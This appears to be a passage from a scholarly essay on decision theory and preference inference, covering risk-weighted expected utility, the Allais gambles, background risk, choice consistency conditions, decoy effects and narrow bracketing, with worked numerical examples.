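The philosopher Lara Buchak adds a third attitude to the beliefs and values of expected utility theory. In her *risk-weighted expected utility* (REU) theory, people also differ in how much they take into account what happens in worse states compared with better ones. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends the view that anyone who maximises REU is rational, even where their choices break the rules of expected utility theory. Easwaran (2026) notes in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that the economist John Quiggin proposed the formula in 1982 to describe how people choose, and that Buchak later gave it a normative interpretation.

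To apply it, one puts the outcomes of an act in order from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. The person is sure of at least u₁. Each step up from there adds the size of the improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(P(u ≥ u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(P(u ≥ uₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The *risk function* r turns probabilities into weights. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. In Buchak's usual example of a cautious person, r(p) = p², so a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%. With this function, the REU of a gamble is the average result of the worse of two independent plays, because the chance that both plays reach some level is the square of the chance that one does.

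Take a gamble that yields utility 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/3. In detail,

REU = 0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now merge the two lower outcomes. Taken alone, they amount to an even chance of 0 or 1, which has an REU of (1/2)² = 1/4. Putting that value back into the gamble gives

REU = 1/4 + (1/3)² × (2 − 1/4) = 4/9

Expected utility is 1 under both descriptions. REU falls because merging changes the risks. It raises the worst outcome from 0 to 1/4 but makes it twice as likely.

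Giving the merged outcome a value of 3/8 would bring the total back to 5/9, but the right value depends on the rest of the gamble. If the remaining outcome is −1 instead of 2, the same even chance of 0 or 1 becomes the better part of the gamble, and the value that gives the right total is 1/4. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) accepts that sub-gambles, the parts of a gamble that are themselves gambles, have no fixed utility. The theory therefore applies only to final outcomes, those whose value to the person does not depend on anything further about the world.

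The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that REU maximisers lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. Buchak replies that they can still simplify in natural ways, though she grants that the theory has drawbacks. She also sees its need for more facts as an advantage, because it reflects what is ultimately relevant to the decision. That may be reasonable for a person thinking about her own life, but it makes things harder for an observer, who cannot work out what any of Ruth's choices imply about her attitude to risk until he knows where her final outcomes lie.

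### The Allais gambles

Buchak supports the theory with choices that many people find sensible and that expected utility theory cannot accommodate. The most famous come from the French economist Maurice Allais:

| | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B because they would rather have a certain $1 million than run even a small risk of getting nothing. Many of them also prefer C to D, because they will probably get nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize. Switching from A to B trades an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Switching from D to C is the same trade. In expected utility theory, the trade has the same value in both pairs, so anyone who accepts it in one should accept it in the other.

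REU allows the two answers to differ. Buchak sets the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million at 0, 1 and 2, and uses r(p) = p². B then has a value of 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, just under A's value of 1, while C has a value of 0.02 and D has a value of 0.0121. The theory thus gives the common pattern of A over B and C over D without unusual utilities.

### A million dollars as part of a life

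But $1 million is not a final outcome. Thoma and Weisberg point out that the winner may still fall ill, lose the money in a crash or a lawsuit, or have a much better life than anyone expected. Buchak herself holds that the theory should apply to the lives that might follow the prize, and Thoma and Weisberg test whether it still gives the Allais pattern when applied to those lives.

They model the life a person expects without any prize as a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Winning $1 million moves the centre of the curve to 1, and winning $5 million moves it to 2. Gamble A becomes a single curve centred on 1. Gamble B becomes a mixture of three, in proportion to the chances of the three prizes. With r(p) = p² as before, the results are:

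| | Money as the final outcome | Whole lives as the final outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 | 0.113 |
| B | 0.9901 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.073 | 0.093 |
| D | 0.0121 | −0.079 | 0.091 |

B now ranks above A, while C still ranks above D. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would make the same two choices, so REU no longer has an advantage over expected utility theory, which it was meant to replace.

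Two plays of A always give a million each, so background luck alone decides which life is worse, and the worse one falls short of the average by 0.113. Two plays of B give different prizes about a fifth of the time. In those cases, the smaller prize nearly always belongs to the worse life, so background luck averages out and has almost no effect. Uncertainty about the rest of life therefore lowers the value of the "safe" option, A, more than that of the risky one, B, and A's initial lead was only 0.0099.

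Thoma and Weisberg chose a standard deviation of 0.2 to be charitable, which makes the million worth five standard deviations. Someone with these expectations would be more than 99.99997% sure that life without the money will turn out worse than she would normally expect with it. Larger standard deviations, which they examined up to 1, only increase B's lead.

They also varied the risk function, trying r(p) = pˣ for values of x from 1 to 10. A higher x means more caution, and A does eventually overtake B. By then, however, D has already overtaken C, so the pattern fails at the other end. Combining different values of x with smaller standard deviations gave these results:

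| Standard deviation | Values of x that give the Allais pattern |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | from 2.05 to almost 2.9 |
| 0.15 | some values between 2.2 and 2.7 |
| 0.19 | some values between 2.5 and 2.6 |
| 0.20 | none found |

A standard deviation of 0.1 allows the widest range of caution, but a person would have to be sure, to more than twenty decimal places, that bad luck will not cancel out the million. At 0.19, only people within a narrow range of caution would show the pattern, which is hard to reconcile with how common it is. Their caution would also have to be extreme. If people value money in proportion to its amount, someone with x = 2 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299, and someone with x = 3 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $699.

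Money also buys protection from misfortune, so Thoma and Weisberg let the curves narrow as the prizes grow. The Allais pattern then reappeared for some combinations, but only when x was between 2.1 and 2.7 and there was very little uncertainty about life after winning either prize. They doubt that reproducing the pattern this way would help. People say they choose A because it guarantees them a million dollars, so a model in which they choose it for its effect on their long-term security would predict their choice correctly but explain it wrongly.

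Caring even more about the worst outcome would not help either. Easwaran extends REU so that the worst outcome can carry infinite weight while the other outcomes still count when the worst ones tie. If money is the final outcome, someone with these weights takes A whatever else B offers, because A guarantees at least a million and B could bring nothing. But if either gamble could be followed by the worst possible life, say one cut short by a painful illness, the worst outcomes tie. The decision then depends on the finite weights of everything else, so the guaranteed million is no longer enough to settle it.

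### Buchak's replies

Buchak answers Thoma and Weisberg partly by changing the numbers. If $1 million has a utility of 1, a utility of 2 for $5 million is probably too high. On a logarithmic scale, often used to represent the falling value of extra money, the ratio of the two utilities is below 2 for anyone who starts with less than about $340,000. With a ratio of 1.3, r(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern at a standard deviation of 0.1. But on the logarithmic scale the ratio is 1.3 only for someone who starts with about $5,000, and Buchak concedes that a standard deviation of 0.1 is implausibly small.

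She therefore changes the shape of the curves as well. A life with the million will probably be very good, with a small chance of being much worse, so its curve should have a long tail on the left, while the curve for a life without it should have a long tail on the right. Buchak recovers the Allais pattern with such curves and gives their spread as 0.17. In this model, life with the million has a 0.3% chance of falling below 0.5, and life without it has the same chance of rising above 0.5.

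In the skewed curve, 0.17 is the scale parameter. Skewing a curve makes it narrower, so the standard deviation is only about 0.106. The chance that life with the million turns out no better than the average life without it is about one in three million, close to the figure in Thoma and Weisberg's charitable model. The skew therefore adds some plausibility at the lower end, but it takes away more at the upper end, where the chance that someone who wins $1 million does as well as the average winner of $5 million is about one in 200 million. It is also unclear why the curve for life with the million should have a long tail only on the left, since the million makes very good lives more likely as well as very bad ones less likely.

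Buchak's other reply does not depend on the numbers. She argues that a thought experiment sets its own boundaries. Someone who answers the trolley problem by offering to jump onto the tracks has not accepted the question, and neither has someone who answers Allais's problem by worrying about what might go wrong after winning the million. People who accept the question as posed are choosing between final outcomes, and REU describes their reasoning correctly. If they are in fact choosing between whole lives, they are misapplying that reasoning, but REU still captures a kind of reasoning that expected utility theory misses.

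She cites evidence about people's reasons. In one of the psychologist Kenneth MacCrimmon's experiments in the 1960s, about 40% of the subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% picked the argument for them as the more logical of two prepared answers. In a second experiment, 50% picked that argument. Adam Oliver's 2003 study used health outcomes, which are closer to being final than money is. Fourteen of the 38 participants showed the Allais pattern, but only seven gave reasons for both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three mixed the two. Joyce's rival explanation is that people overvalue losses, and that what they count as a loss changes with the description. The sample is far too small to settle much, but it suggests that people can make the same pair of choices for different reasons.

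The reply is a reasonable defence of REU as an account of how people think about idealised gambles, but it considerably limits what we can infer about their preferences. A person's answer to Allais's question would show how she ranks prizes that settle everything she cares about, and no real prize does that. An REU maximiser with Thoma and Weisberg's expectations should take B if someone offers her the actual million.

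### Where to stop

One could avoid this conclusion by letting people choose how far ahead to look. Thoma and Weisberg quote the philosopher Edward McClennen, who held that "evaluation of risks and uncertainties requires some sort of closure". On this view, a person treats the outcomes at her chosen horizon as final, and nothing beyond it affects her evaluation. Someone who looks no further than the money can then choose A without making a mistake.

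Suppose Tom considers only the money, while Ruth also considers the life it might buy. Both have the same utilities and the same risk function, r(p) = p². Tom takes A and Ruth takes B. An observer who assumes that both considered only the money will conclude that Tom is cautious and Ruth is not, although they differ only in how far ahead they looked. The observer could make the same mistake about one person who looks further ahead on one day than on another.

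Thoma and Weisberg object that McClennen's view makes REU's recommendations very sensitive to framing. Someone facing the Allais problem leaves out details she would probably care about elsewhere, such as the interest she could earn on the million or a disease that would keep her from enjoying it. Her ultimate values would have to change with her horizon, and they suspect that few decision theorists would accept that. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* argues that this sensitivity also weakens REU as an explanation of choice. The paper presents the risk function as a fairly stable trait of character, somewhere between prudence and venturesomeness, but the function doesn't capture a steady disposition if the choices it predicts depend on how a person happens to frame her decisions.

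People need shortcuts, but Thoma and Weisberg argue that expected utility is a better shortcut than REU, even for someone who accepts Buchak's theory. Buchak herself notes that, on plausible assumptions, the two theories recommend much the same choices once outcomes are described in full detail. Because expected utility is partition invariant, applying it to the short description would usually bring a person close to what REU recommends for her life as a whole, while applying REU to that description might not.

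### Background risk and the small gamble

The problem extends well beyond Buchak's theory. In *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) consider anyone who prefers more wealth to less and cares only about the probability of ending up with each amount. They ask whether such a person can turn down a small favourable gamble, such as an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, when the rest of her wealth is also uncertain. Rabin's calibration theorem raises a related problem only for expected utility, while their result also applies to REU and most other theories.

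Winning the gamble lifts her to a given level of wealth, say $50,000, if she would otherwise have fallen short by $11 or less. Losing it drops her below that level if she would otherwise have cleared it by less than $10. When her wealth is uncertain by hundreds of dollars, she is about as likely to be a few dollars short as a few dollars clear, so the $11 range below the level is more probable than the $10 range above it. If this holds at every level of wealth, accepting the gamble raises her chance of reaching each level. Economists then say that accepting *stochastically dominates* rejecting. She could turn the gamble down only if she preferred a lower chance of reaching these levels.

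The argument requires that the probability of different levels of wealth not rise too steeply anywhere. Mu and colleagues measure this by what they call the exponential size of the background risk, which is larger when severe losses are more common relative to mild ones. They prove that accepting is dominant whenever the gamble's average gain is positive and its riskiness, on a standard index, is no greater than this size. For the $11 gamble, a standard deviation of $200 in her other wealth is enough if that wealth follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with thicker tails. An ordinary bell curve has tails too thin for the theorem, but the result still holds if her wealth cannot fall below zero. In that case, with average wealth of $100,000, the standard deviation has to be at least $3,319.

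The value of $100,000 invested in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after a day and $15,000 after a year. Mu and colleagues compare this risk with a survey by Barberis, Huang and Thaler of an American bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million. In the survey, 71% of the clients said they would refuse an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. It is hard to believe they would refuse because they want a lower chance of being rich. More likely, they considered the gamble separately from their investments. If so, their caution shows how they treat $500 in isolation and would be a poor guide to how they want their savings managed.

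### The farmer's bet

Mu and colleagues assume that the gamble is independent of everything else that affects the person's wealth. Many real bets are not. Consider a farmer whose utility for money is its square root, so that he dislikes risk. He earns £900 if it rains and £100 if there is a drought, and he thinks the two equally likely. Without a bet, his expected utility is

½ × √900 + ½ × √100 = 20

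Someone offers him a bet that loses £320 if it rains and wins £280 if there is a drought. He would end up with £580 or £380, for an expected utility of about 21.8, so he accepts. An observer who sees only the bet, and doesn't know about the farm, sees him accept a 50-50 gamble that loses £20 on average and infers that he likes risk, although he is using the bet as insurance against drought.

It gets worse if the observer watches him decide about a smaller bet that comes in two versions:

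| | Average result | Farmer's expected utility if he accepts | His choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose £80 if it rains, win £70 in a drought | −£5 | 20.8 | accepts |
| Lose £80 on heads, win £70 on tails | −£5 | 19.3 | rejects |

The odds and the sums are the same in both rows. No rule based only on odds and sums can lead someone to accept one bet and reject the other, so the observer will think that the farmer is inconsistent. But the farmer is maximising expected utility throughout. At his two levels of income, an extra pound is worth three times as much to him in a drought as in rain, and the coin lands independently of the weather. If the observer instead assumed that the farmer was neutral about risk, he could explain small bets on the weather by supposing that the farmer thinks a drought three times as likely as rain. Ruth's umbrella produced the same distortion in the observer's estimate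 of her beliefs.

*Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations* traces a rule that Allais proposed, based on average and variance, to such hidden connections. Under suitable conditions, the same argument yields David Bell's formula, which allows for elation and disappointment, and Soo Hong Chew's "weighted linear" utility. An observer who finds that one of these formulas fits a person's choices may have discovered a feature of her surroundings instead of her taste for risk.

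This explanation works less well for the Allais gambles, where a random draw decides the prize. If people believe the draw has nothing to do with the rest of their lives, there is no correlation to leave out. But they might not trust the draw. Bordley and Hazen (1991), in *SSB and Weighted Linear Utility As Expected Utility with Suspicion*, describe a person who treats the prize attached to an event as evidence about how likely the event is. If a stranger offers Ruth £5,000 should a particular horse win, she may reasonably lower her estimate of the horse's chances. Such a person maximises expected utility, but because her probabilities change with the offer, under reasonable circumstances she can behave as though she were maximising weighted linear utility.

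An observer who studies both parts of the person's life separately may still be unable to recover the missing correlation. *Uncertainty from the small to the large* (2021) models someone who faces two decision problems with different states and prizes, while the observer sees no bet that depends on both. Under the paper's version of expected utility, her choices determine her beliefs about each problem and the value she places on every pair of prizes, but not always how likely she thinks the various combinations of states are. If the values of the two prizes simply add up, the correlation does not affect any of her choices, so the observer cannot infer it from them. The observer would have to ask about a bet that depends on both problems, such as one that pays only if it rains and the price of wheat falls.

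## Adding and removing options

An observer who offers someone an extra bet to learn more about her preferences also changes the set of options she is choosing from. Most methods of inferring preferences assume that adding or removing an option does not change how a person ranks the others. If Ruth ranks the bus above the bicycle, a new tram line should not reverse that ranking, and if she switches to the tram, she should go back to the bus when the tram breaks down. People do not always choose this way, sometimes for good reasons, and what an observer can still infer about them depends on the reason.

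### From pairs to larger sets

Suppose the planners of the tram line ask Ruth to choose from two ways of travelling at a time. Once the line opens she will have three. Two conditions let the planners predict the larger choice from the smaller ones:

- *Contraction consistency*: if she is willing to take an option from a set, she is also willing to take it from any smaller set that still contains it.
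- *Expansion consistency*: if she is willing to take an option from each of two sets, she is also willing to take it from the two sets combined.

Say she takes the tram over both the bus and the bicycle, and the bus over the bicycle. Expansion consistency implies that she is willing to take the tram from all three. Contraction consistency implies that she is not willing to take the bus or the bicycle, because she rejects each of them when it is paired with the tram. The planners can therefore rank the tram first, the bus second and the bicycle third. The same reasoning shows that she is willing to take an option from a set of any size exactly when she is willing to take it in a pair with each of the others. With ten ways of travelling, 45 pairwise choices are enough to predict her choices from all 1,013 sets of two or more options.

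If either condition fails, the same method gives wrong predictions:

| | Bus or bicycle | Bus or tram | Bicycle or tram | What the pairs predict for all three | What she takes from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | bus | tram | tram | tram | tram |
| Contraction fails | bus | bus | bicycle | bus | bus or bicycle |
| Expansion fails | either | either | bicycle | bus or bicycle | only the bicycle |

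Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, cite the result that if Ruth never has ties and always takes exactly one option, contraction consistency alone is enough for her choices to fit a single ranking. The condition also rules out circular choices. If she took the bus over the bicycle, the bicycle over the tram and the tram over the bus, anything she took from all three would be something she had rejected in a pair. When ties are possible, a ranking requires a slightly stronger expansion condition: if two options tie in a small set, she must be willing to take both or neither from a larger one.

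Ruth violated contraction consistency because she chose the bus when her only other option was the bicycle, but chose the bicycle when her neighbour also offered a lift. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) gives a simpler example. A diner chooses apple pie over brownies, then switches to brownies on hearing that there is also crème caramel. Without anything like Ruth's embarrassment to explain the switch, one might well doubt that the diner is rational.

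### The last apple and the cup of tea

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) argued that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. In one of his examples, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the bowl or nothing, and politely takes nothing. Had there been two apples, she would have taken one. Another guest avoids taking the largest slice of cake, so she picks the middle-sized slice from three, but the smallest when only the two smaller slices are left. Both guests violate contraction consistency by following ordinary rules of politeness.

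In another of Sen's examples, a visitor would stay for tea, but not once the host also offers cocaine. She violates the same condition for a different reason, which is that she learns from the offer what sort of house she is visiting. The second apple changes the meaning of the first guest's choice, because taking an apple no longer deprives anyone else of one, but it gives her no information she needed.

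Information is the easier of the two for an observer to handle, because the person's underlying values can stay the same. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published an early version of the tea case in 1957, in which a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when frog's legs are also on the menu. Suppose that steak is worth 10 to him from a good cook and 0 from a bad one, while chicken is worth 6 from either. If he thinks the cook is as likely to be bad as good, steak has an expected utility of 5 and he orders chicken. If frog's legs persuade him that the cook is 80% likely to be good, its expected utility rises to 8 and he orders steak. His ranking of steak and chicken changes with the menu, but the utilities stay the same, and an observer who knew them could predict both orders.

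Removing the extra option would help to show whether it changed the choice by giving the chooser information or by changing what the choice means. If the waiter says the frog's legs have run out, the customer still has his evidence about the cook and should still order steak. If someone else takes the second apple, the polite guest no longer has a reason to think it polite to take the first.

The difference also matters to anyone acting on the person's behalf. A host who has watched the second guest choose from three slices might conclude that she likes the middle one best and serve it to her next time, when she may have wanted the largest and avoided it only because taking it would be rude. She could eat the largest without being rude if the host served it to her. Sen made a similar point in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) with a guest at a garden party, who would be delighted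 if the host led her to the most comfortable chair but would not rush to it herself. The chair she chooses is therefore poor evidence of where she would like to sit, even though it is good evidence of where she will sit if left alone.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Planners usually work with the shares of many people who choose each option. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a simple rule for these in 1959. Each option *x* has a fixed weight *v*(*x*), and its share of the choices from a set is its weight divided by the total weight of the set:

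P(x from S) = v(x) / Σ v(y), adding over every y in S

Under this rule, the ratio between the shares of two options never depends on what else is available. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a name some economists also use for contraction consistency. It implies that any new option takes customers from the existing ones in proportion to their shares. Forecasters have made this assumption about soft drinks, colleges and transport, and many methods of learning goals from human choices make it too.

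The standard counterexample involves buses. Suppose 50 of 100 commuters cycle and 50 take a red bus, so the two options have equal weights. The bus company then puts blue buses on the same route, identical except for the paint. As a blue bus is as good as a red one, it gets the same weight, and Luce's rule predicts a third of the commuters for each option. But 17 cyclists are not going to give up their bicycles because of a coat of paint. More likely, the passengers split evenly between the colours:

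| | Bicycle | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue buses | 50 | 50 | – |
| Luce's prediction | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Likely result | 50 | 25 | 25 |

The rule also gives wrong predictions when an option is removed. A planner who arrives after the blue buses are introduced will infer that the bicycle has twice the weight of a red bus. If the company then withdraws the blue buses, the planner will expect 67 people to cycle, but only 50 will.

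These commuters are all consistent. Half rank the bicycle above any bus, half rank it below, and no one cares about the colour. The ratio between the shares changed because only people who were already willing to take a bus chose the blue ones. A violation of independence in the shares is therefore not evidence that anyone's preferences have changed.

A weaker condition, *regularity*, gives better evidence. It requires only that adding an option never raise the share of people who choose an existing one. If everyone satisfies contraction consistency, everyone who takes the red bus from the larger set also takes it from the smaller one, so adding an option cannot raise the red bus's share. If the share rises, and the people choosing are otherwise alike, some of them must have violated contraction consistency. In 1977 Luce called regularity the only general property of choice probabilities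 that no experiment had disproved.

### A beer that nobody buys

Five years later, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, reported an experiment that broke it. They asked 153 business students to choose between products described by two numbers, such as these six-packs of beer:

| | Price | Quality out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
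| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

No one has a reason to buy the decoy, since the target costs the same and is better. The competitor isn't as clearly better than the decoy, because it costs more. Huber and his co-authors used six kinds of product, and placed the decoy next to one product for some groups and next to its rival for others. The decoys attracted only about 2% of choices, but they raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, including one in which a car's share went from 44% to 66%. This is the *attraction effect*. It is the opposite of the effect in the bus example, where the new option takes customers from the option it most resembles.

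Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again without the decoys. Out of 558 choices, 69 went to the target only when the decoy was present, and 40 only when it was absent. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it. Huber and colleagues attribute the small difference to students repeating their earlier answers. That may be right, but the 40 switches to the target after the decoy was removed also suggest that many students had no firm ranking of these products.

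The usual explanation is that the decoy distorts the comparison. It widens the range of quality from 20 points to 30, so the competitor's lead of 20 looks smaller. The target is also clearly better than the decoy, which may count in its favour when people compare products two at a time. But Huber and colleagues also suggest that students might assume that every beer on the list is popular, and want to choose what others would choose. A student who reasons that way treats the decoy as information, much as the restaurant customer treated the frog's legs, though here the information is wrong.

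*Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, a meta-analysis of the early experiments, found that decoys changed the relative shares of the original options throughout, which violates independence. They increased the target's own share only when the target was the higher-quality brand. Such an increase violates regularity and is the clearest sign of inconsistency.

### When decoys work

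The effect became a standard topic in marketing courses, but Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) suspected in *The Limits of Attraction* that it depended on describing products by numbers. In one of their 38 studies, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, with a 23% chance of $507 as the decoy. Some participants read the probabilities as percentages, and others saw them as shaded parts of a wheel. Another study used televisions, with picture quality shown by either a rating or a photograph.

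| Target and presentation | Share without decoy | Share with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 28% chance of $516, percentages | 14% | 28% |
| 28% chance of $516, wheel | 24% | 26% |
| 28% chance of $33, percentages | 21% | 37% |
| 28% chance of $33, wheel | 34% | 35% |
| $350 television, rating | 33% | 57% |
| $350 television, photograph | 53% | 35% |

In 27 studies where people could taste, touch or see at least one of the relevant qualities, or read a verbal description of it, the decoy never produced a significant attraction effect. It sometimes seemed to make people less likely to choose the target. When Frederick and colleagues offered diluted grape Kool-Aid alongside the normal kind, the share choosing normal grape fell from 53% to 39%, though this could be chance. They also failed to reproduce a famous result about magazine subscriptions. In the original study, with 59 business students, adding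 a print-only subscription at the same price as a combined print and web subscription raised the combined subscription's share from 43% to 72%. In the replication, with 2,003 web users, the combined subscription's share was 25% without the print-only option and 21% with it.

The attraction effect does not require numbers, however. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that animals, which don't read numerals, also show the effect. Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, list successful experiments with bar charts, scatter plots and rectangles. They also describe an experiment by Liu and Trueblood in which people chose between tasks described by numbers and showed no attraction effect. In the registered report's own experiment, where the options were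 apartments, the effect was robust across conditions, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs.

The decoy probably works best when people can easily see that it is worse than the target but not worse than the competitor. *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* supports this explanation. It reports only a weak, non-significant effect with the usual rectangles, and argues that the size of the effect depends on how clear this difference is. The difference is harder to judge from a photograph of a hotel room than from a rating. But the explanation doesn't fit the study with the $33 prize, where the decoy offered the same 28% chance of only $30. That should have been obviously worse even on a wheel, yet the decoy had no effect.

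Shops provide a more realistic test. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They compared 20 pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and the other better rated on a wine app, and inferred what else was on the shelf from other customers' purchases in the same shop that day. When one wine in a pair was both cheaper and better than the average of the other wines, its share against its rival rose by roughly one percentage point. The strength of the effect depended on each customer's past wine purchases. Shops were not assigned their stock at random, so local tastes might explain some of the increase. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 such effects and found that too few involved real purchases,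 but the attraction effect was among the best supported.

Decoys are therefore a bigger concern in a questionnaire that lists prices and ratings than in a record of purchases. Someone who used the choices of Huber's students to infer how much people value quality might get a noticeably different answer if he left one unpopular beer off the list. With the supermarket's customers, the difference would probably be too small to matter.

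### Writing the context into the outcome

A defender of consistency can reply that Sen's guests never broke the rules, because the observer described their options badly. The first guest refused *the last apple* and accepted *an apple with another left in the bowl*, which are different options. On this description, the smaller set is no longer part of the larger one, so contraction consistency does not apply. Similarly, "tea when only tea is offered" and "tea when cocaine is also offered" are different outcomes, and the visitor may rank them differently.

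Redescribing options in this way could excuse any inconsistency. A student who switches cars because of a decoy could be said to prefer "car A beside a worse car" to "car A alone". The philosopher John Broome, quoted by Baccelli and Mongin, therefore proposed that two outcomes count as distinct only when something about them "makes it rational to have a preference between them". Taking the last apple counts as a distinct outcome because it leaves someone else without one. Adding a worse car to the list does not make car A better, so the student's switch is still inconsistent. Broome's limit thus separates meaning and information from distortion, at least in clear cases. The case is less clear for a manager who has to justify a purchase to a committee, since she may have good reason to want a car that is visibly better than another on the list.

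Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" ambiguous here. It could mean only that the guest's choice makes sense given that she wants to be polite, or it could also require that politeness was appropriate. They also accept the philosopher James Dreier's objection that an observer may think of a good reason for someone's choices that was not her reason. If the guest refused the last apple because she was confused about what was on offer, she is not consistent just because a polite person could have made the same choice. Dreier would ask the person how she distinguishes the outcomes. That is easy with apples, but it brings back the introspective questions that revealed preference was supposed to avoid.

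A redescription can also fail once someone works it out in full. A popular defence of the Allais choices (A over B and C over D) is that getting nothing after turning down a guaranteed million brings regret, so it is a different outcome from getting nothing when that was likely anyway.

Baccelli and Mongin test this defence by imagining that one of 100 numbered balls decides the prizes:

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
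|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $5 million | nothing | $1 million |
| C | $5 million | nothing | nothing |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |

Regret comes from comparing a prize with what the rejected gamble would have paid on the same ball. On the first 11 balls, the comparison between A and B is the same as the one between D and C. On the other 89, the two gambles in each pair pay the same, so there is nothing to regret. Someone who avoids regret and takes A must therefore also take D, but the Allais pattern is A and C. Baccelli and Mongin then try disappointment, which comes from comparing a prize with what the same gamble would have paid on other balls. The redescription was meant to save the principle that the 89 balls on which both gambles pay the same should not affect the choice between them, and disappointment produces the Allais pattern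 only by violating that principle.

The psychologist Amos Tversky warned in 1975 that without constraints, one can always interpret the outcomes so that the axioms hold, which leaves the theory empty. For example, if a redescription treats "an apple from a bowl of two" and "an apple from a bowl of three" as different outcomes, an observer who watches the guest choose from the first bowl has no ranking to apply to the second.

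He needs a rule for how the context matters. Baccelli and Mongin discuss one by Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura, who first remove the options that a norm forbids and then apply the consistency conditions to what remains. Baccelli and Mongin object that contraction consistency then holds only trivially in Sen's example, because the slice the guest refuses was never a permissible choice. That is true of Sen's two sets, but the rule does constrain other choices. Suppose the guest never takes the largest slice, and picks 100 grams from slices of 60, 80, 100 and 120. Bossert and Suzumura's rule implies that she will also pick 100 grams from slices of 60, 100 and 140. Ordinary contraction consistency implies nothing about that choice, because the first plate had no 140-gram slice.

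The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, commenting on Baccelli and Mongin, prefers to keep the expected utility rule and constrain the utility function, though he acknowledges that this may be less convenient for some purposes. For the cake, one could give each slice one unit of utility per 20 grams and subtract 3 units for the rudeness of taking the largest. This gives the same predictions as the strict norm for both plates above, and for Sen's example if his slices weigh 60, 80 and 100 grams. The two accounts give different predictions for a plate with slices of 20 and 100 grams. Under the norm, she takes the small slice. Under the utility function, the large slice has a utility of 5 − 3 = 2 and the small one has 1, so she takes the large slice despite the rudeness. An observer who offered her that plate would learn which account to use for the next plate.

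## Choices considered one at a time

The guest's choice from the next plate may also depend on whether she has just eaten a slice from the last one. People rarely face a choice in isolation, and they can group their choices in different ways. Ruth *brackets narrowly* when she considers each morning's bus fare on its own. Someone who *brackets broadly* works out what every combination of options would leave her with and picks the best one.

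Two people can rank outcomes the same way and still choose differently if one brackets narrowly and the other broadly. When they face two decisions, the narrow bracketer applies the ranking to the options in each decision separately, while the broad bracketer applies it to all the totals she could reach by taking one option from each. An observer sees only what a person chose, so to infer her ranking he has to know or assume how she grouped the decisions.

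### The same chance at two prices

The classic demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 paper. They asked people to look at both of these decisions before answering:

| | Option | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | A: gain $240 for certain | 84% |
| | B: 25% chance of gaining $1,000, otherwise nothing | 16% |
| Second decision | C: lose $750 for certain | 13% |
| | D: 75% chance of losing $1,000, otherwise nothing | 87% |

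Most people, 73%, chose both A and D. Adding up the results shows what they gave up:

| | 25% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and D | gain $240 | lose $760 |
| B and C | gain $250 | lose $750 |

B and C together have the same odds as A and D together, but leave a person $10 better off in either case. Anyone who prefers more money to less would therefore prefer B and C, yet at most 13% of people chose both. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the two combined options as a single choice, everyone took the better one.

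Picking A and D together is a bad trade. Someone who picks A sells a 25% chance of $1,000 for $240. The second decision is easier to follow if one imagines that she has already lost $1,000. C then gives her back $250 for certain, and D gives her a 25% chance of getting back the $1,000. If she picks D, she pays $250 for the same chance she sold for $240.

An observer who recorded her two choices could probably predict her answers well if the questions came up again one at a time. But he would make a mistake if he used those choices to pick a pair for her, because he would pick A and D, which she would reject as soon as she saw the totals.

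### Refusing a small bet at every level of wealth

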